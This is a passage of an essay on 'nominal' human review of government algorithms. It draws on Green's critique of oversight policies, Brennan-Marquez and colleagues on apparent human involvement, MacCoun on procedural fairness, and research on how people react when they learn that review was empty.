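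A skeuomorph is a design feature that has lost its function but survives as an ornament, like the shutter click of a phone camera. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues apply the idea to people. In their example, a clerk at a Connecticut vehicle registration office turns away a driver whose insurance card is on a phone instead of on paper. The driver argues because a person seems open to argument, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception. The state later began to accept digital cards, which made the system more forgiving without making it more human.

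A nominal reviewer belongs in the same cell as the clerk, although the fit is imperfect because the reviewer could help but signs files unread, whereas the clerk may be unable to help even when willing. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that their table is a simplification, because influence comes in degrees and people may know that a human is involved but misjudge what the human does. Applicants can easily make this mistake when they receive a letter signed by an official.

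The mismatch can harm people who want to contest a decision. They direct their arguments at someone who cannot or will not act on them, and may not look for a supervisor, court or ombudsman who would. Under European law, they may also lose safeguards if the organisation successfully claims that a person was involved. Faux automation, by contrast, leads people to blame the software for mistakes that hidden workers made.

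The mismatch also makes it harder for the public to decide what it wants. Citizens who learn that officials only appear to decide could draw at least three conclusions:

- The agency should automate the decision openly. It then needs to tell people, as some laws require of chatbots.
- A person should really decide. The agency then has to pay for this, and even people who support it may disagree about when the person should step in and with what powers.
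- The appearance of a human is worth keeping, as it might be with a care robot whose human manner comforts patients.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that the benefits of a mismatch between apparent and actual human involvement may sometimes outweigh the deception, but that the public can weigh the two only if it knows about the deception. Citizens who believe that officials already decide have no reason to discuss whether the mismatch is justified. This is a good reason for disclosure even if people turn out not to mind nominal review.

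The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how often having a nominal reviewer stops people from complaining. People who already distrust an agency may complain no matter who signed the letter.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, turns from individual decisions to the laws and guidelines that call for a reviewer. He examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines that word precisely. His argument runs roughly as follows:

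1. Governments recognise that algorithms can be inaccurate, biased and inflexible, and allow their use on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably provide this oversight.
3. The condition therefore leaves the original dangers largely in place.
4. It also reassures policymakers and the public, and moves responsibility from the agency's leaders and the software's vendor to the official who operates it.
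5. Oversight policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms and make it harder to hold the people who chose them to account.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the accuracy of COMPAS risk scores and about due process, but allowed judges to use the scores with discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the scores. Green objects that if the scores may not change sentences, there is no point in using them, and if they may, the court's worries still apply. The court could reply that a score may decide a close case, but then its accuracy matters a great deal to some defendants, and a judge's discretion does not make the score more accurate.

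Green also describes how organisations use oversight to defend themselves. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed to its limitations, the service called it merely a "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software. The three companies behind the system blamed the way officers had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

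An officer who arrests someone because of a match from such a system has made a serious mistake, so the discipline may have been fair. But the chief and the vendors had decided that officers would use the system. Blaming only the officers would put them in a moral crumple zone, even though they had more control than a reviewer with a few seconds per file.

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. Some of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the algorithm, and Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a risk tool's errors. His conclusion needs only the weaker claim, which the evidence supports, that an agency cannot assume its staff will catch errors and has to show that they do.

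There is less evidence that oversight reassures the public. The documents show that agencies and courts cite oversight in defence of their algorithms. Allegheny County, for instance, expected few unintended harms from its tool because its workers were willing to use their discretion. That does not show whether residents were reassured. Chen and colleagues warned of human-washing after their court experiments suggested that people can find a barely checked algorithm as fair as a human judge. Other experiments, however, found that a reviewer added little or nothing to perceived fairness.

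The charge of human-washing has three parts: the process is flawed, human review does not fix it, and people accept the process because of the review. Green's work mainly supports the first two, while the experiments support the third, but only for imaginary cases. Proving the charge against a particular agency would require evidence for all three parts from the same system.

Green adds that even excellent reviewers could not make some systems acceptable. People who oppose facial recognition because it expands police surveillance would gain nothing from an officer who removed every false match, since the surveillance would then work better and be harder to oppose. Only people who already object to the system's purpose will find this argument persuasive, but it shows that accuracy and legitimacy are separate questions, even when the review is real.

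### Asking before the agency buys the system

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it for important decisions. He does not want the algorithms to run without reviewers.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is suitable. It has to rule out uses that would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. It then considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if open and rigorous tests have shown that it is accurate and fair enough for the stakes. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the deciding. In mixed cases, people should decide without the algorithm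 unless research shows that it improves their decisions.

The report also has to show that the planned oversight works. Green suggests experiments with members of the public first, because they are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. Before signing a contract, a benefits agency could give its caseworkers files with known errors to see how many they catch. It would also have to keep monitoring how caseworkers use the system.

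In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body has to approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. Departments must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, which the council discusses at an open meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

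This would make it harder for leaders to blame the reviewer later. If an agency had no evidence that its staff could catch the errors, its decision to rely on them would be on record. Green would still hold reviewers accountable, but less so where nobody could reasonably have expected them to do the job.

However, a council can also become a nominal reviewer. Its members might approve a long technical report without reading it, and their vote would then give the algorithm more legitimacy than any official's signature could. Publishing the evidence helps only if journalists, opponents or other experts check it. The proposal can also prolong harm, because where officials working alone make more mistakes than the algorithm would, people continue to suffer those mistakes while the agency gathers its evidence. A time limit on approval, or a small trial, would reduce this harm.

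### Procedures that satisfy people without changing anything

Researchers worried about empty procedures long before agencies used algorithms to decide cases. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes a settlement conference in which the lawyers had agreed on terms, but one feared that his client would refuse because she still wanted a hearing. The judge put on his robe and had her sit in the witness chair of an otherwise empty courtroom. She told her story and then accepted the settlement. An insurance executive also asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings between customers and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest the results.

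The concern is that authorities can use a chance to be heard, respectful treatment and ceremony as an easy way to distract people from unfair outcomes. MacCoun connects this to "false consciousness", the Marxist idea that institutions keep people from seeing how a system works against them. He notes that many scholars dislike the term because it implies that they understand people's interests better than the people themselves do.

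A 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley shows how little influence a procedure needs to offer people to seem fair. Students did a task for which the experimenter set the workload. Some had no say in it. Others heard a tentative workload, gave their opinion, and then got one closer to what they wanted. The experimenter told a third group that his decision was final but that he would still welcome their comments, and after listening to them he repeated the decision.

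The third group still considered the procedure fairer, and felt more in control, than the students who had no say. The students who spoke before the final decision gave the highest fairness ratings, perhaps partly because the experimenter had made a concession. The researchers pointed out that having a say should be even more effective when the decision-maker hides that it won't affect the decision, as an agency with a nominal reviewer does.

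The students may have valued being heard for its own sake, so the experiment does not prove that they were fooled. MacCoun describes a New Jersey programme that offered people in smaller car accident cases an informal hearing before an arbitrator. Officials had hoped to relieve the courts, but the hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92 to 45 percent of cases. Litigants said that telling their side of the story mattered more to them than winning, which suggests that a hearing can benefit people even if it does not change the result.

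A nominal reviewer offers much less than the judge in the robe, who at least listened to the plaintiff. An official who signs a file unread has not heard from the applicant even in writing, so the applicant's satisfaction depends entirely on a false belief about what the official did.

One concern is that a nominal reviewer's signature may reassure people most when they are least able to spot a mistake. According to MacCoun, people judge by the fairness of the procedure when they can't judge the outcome, and that fairness affects them less once they know how others have fared. A rejected loan applicant seldom knows whether the rejection was correct or how similar applicants did.

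MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword. People's wish for voice and dignity helps a diverse society accept decisions when it cannot satisfy everyone, but it also leaves them open to manipulation. He suggests comparing people's beliefs about a procedure with its actual effect on outcomes, as a way to distinguish the benefit from the manipulation without deciding for people what is fair. An agency could ask applicants how many wrong decisions they think its reviewers catch, then plant known errors to measure how many the reviewers actually catch. If applicants say 70 percent and the true figure is 10, its legitimacy depends partly on a misunderstanding that the agency could correct.

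### Three defences

American judges have to withdraw from a case if they are biased or merely appear to be, because the appearance alone could damage people's faith in the courts. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention this as a case in which the law regulates appearances whether or not they affect the result. By analogy, a visible reviewer might be worth having even if the reviewer never changes a decision.

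But a judge's duty to withdraw comes on top of the duty to be impartial, so a court may lose a judge who would have been fair. Nominal review errs in the other direction, by keeping a reviewer who looks effective but is not. The equivalent rule for reviewers would require them to examine the case properly and also to let the applicant see that they did, for instance by answering the applicant's arguments in the letter.

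There are better examples of a person's presence being valuable when they have no power over the outcome. Many people think a doctor should tell a patient in person that they are dying, even if the doctor can do nothing about it. An official could similarly explain an automated refusal with patience and tact. Neither has to pretend to have decided the outcome or to be able to change it.

A second defence is that a weak reviewer is better than none. Suppose a benefits system makes 100,000 decisions a year, and 1,000 are wrong, including 20 that are absurd, such as billing a pensioner four million euros. An official who only glances at each file might catch those 20 and miss the other 980. The official also knows how to reverse a decision, which could be useful if the system suddenly failed. A vendor may also take more care if it knows that somebody will see the output.

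How convincing this is depends on what the agency could do instead. Software can flag a bill for four million euros more cheaply than an official can, and a vendor may take less care if it expects the reviewer to catch its mistakes. If the agency spent the same working hours properly examining a few thousand doubtful files, it might correct far more than 20 errors. If it can manage only a quick glance, it can still write in its letter that "an official checked this decision for obvious errors". This keeps the benefit and lets the applicant know that the rest is still worth checking.

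The third defence is the most serious because it concerns the people whom a rejected system would have helped. Suppose officials working alone get 12 percent of cases wrong and an algorithm would get 6 percent wrong. The public refuses to let the algorithm decide alone but accepts it with a reviewer, who changes almost nothing. By making the algorithm acceptable, the nominal reviewer prevents 600 mistakes in every 10,000 decisions. Someone who cares mainly about results could think this benefit justifies a little deception.

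However, the reviewer's signature would also help an algorithm that got 18 percent of cases wrong. In Waldman and Martin's vignettes about public decisions, adding an overseer raised perceived legitimacy about as much as ten fewer mistakes per hundred decisions would have, even though the overseer didn't prevent any mistakes. Public acceptance is useful here only if the system really is more accurate. An agency has no basis for this defence unless it can prove that the system is more accurate, and it could publish any such proof.

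The error rates may also leave out part of what matters. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi criticise what they call the "Awful Human Argument", that machines should decide because people decide so badly. They accept that people are often biased and inconsistent, but argue that machines change the decision itself by neglecting facts that are hard to quantify. A university's algorithm may predict grades better than its admissions staff do, yet make worse admissions decisions if the university also wants students with unusual experience or a strong reason to study. Solove and Matsumi do not show that this loss always outweighs the gain in accuracy, and the loss may be small for a simple entitlement with clear rules.

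The public may still sometimes accept a system only with a human signature, even when the system is clearly better and the agency has published the evidence. An elected body could then openly approve the signature as a temporary measure and publish figures on how rarely the signers intervene. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that the appearance of human involvement can ease the change to a new technology. But if people would reject the arrangement once they knew how it worked, the agency is overriding their judgment, not just reassuring them. That might be defensible when many lives depend on it, but hardly for routine loans, benefits or job applications.

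### When people find out

Research on people who were offered a say suggests that empty procedures can backfire. The psychologist Robert Folger studied the frustration effect, in which people who had a say end up more dissatisfied than people who had none. MacCoun reports that in work Folger and colleagues published in 1979, people's sense of justice depended partly on what others thought of the result. So a person who has accepted a refusal may change their mind when other applicants call it unfair.

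Folger's later theory helps explain why learning that a review was nominal could hurt. It predicts that people resent an outcome most when they see little justification for it and can easily imagine a better one. Applicants who learn that nobody read their file lose a reason to trust the refusal and can imagine what a proper review would have found. Those who only just missed the threshold should be angriest. In two later experiments, people who had come close to a different result likewise found it most unjust to have no say.

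A survey of 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare organisation examined "pseudo voice", where managers ask for opinions they do not intend to consider. Employees who had more opportunity to speak also spoke up more and reported less conflict in their teams, but this link was weaker the more they thought their manager ignored them. The researchers interpreted this as harm from pseudo voice, but the results suggest that the benefit of having an opportunity to speak shrank rather than clearly reversed. A single survey also can't establish what caused what. The 14 managers who took part reported ignoring staff slightly more than the staff thought they did, so some pseudo voice may have gone unnoticed.

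Eight experiments with customers tested something closer to a broken promise. People whom a company invited to vote assumed that it had made implicit promises, such as not to suppress the result, and reacted badly when it broke them, unless they found the result unacceptable. If the same is true of human review, people who learn that nobody really checked the algorithm may forgive the agency if they think the decisions were right, but resent it if they think the decisions were wrong.

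These findings come from employees and customers who took part themselves, whereas an applicant usually only hears that an official was involved. There seems to be no published experiment in which people accept a reviewed algorithmic decision and then learn that the review was nominal. We therefore don't know whether they would lose only the extra trust they had gained from the reviewer's involvement, or end up trusting the agency less than they would trust one that had automated openly.

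In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that booked appointments by telephone with pauses and "mm-hmm"s that made it sound human. After critics called this deceptive, Google said that the assistant would identify itself. Google could respond quickly because anyone could hear the problem in the recording, whereas people outside an agency can't tell how long an official looked at a file. An agency that fears a backlash also has a reason to keep its review times and override rates secret, so the law may have to require agencies to publish them.
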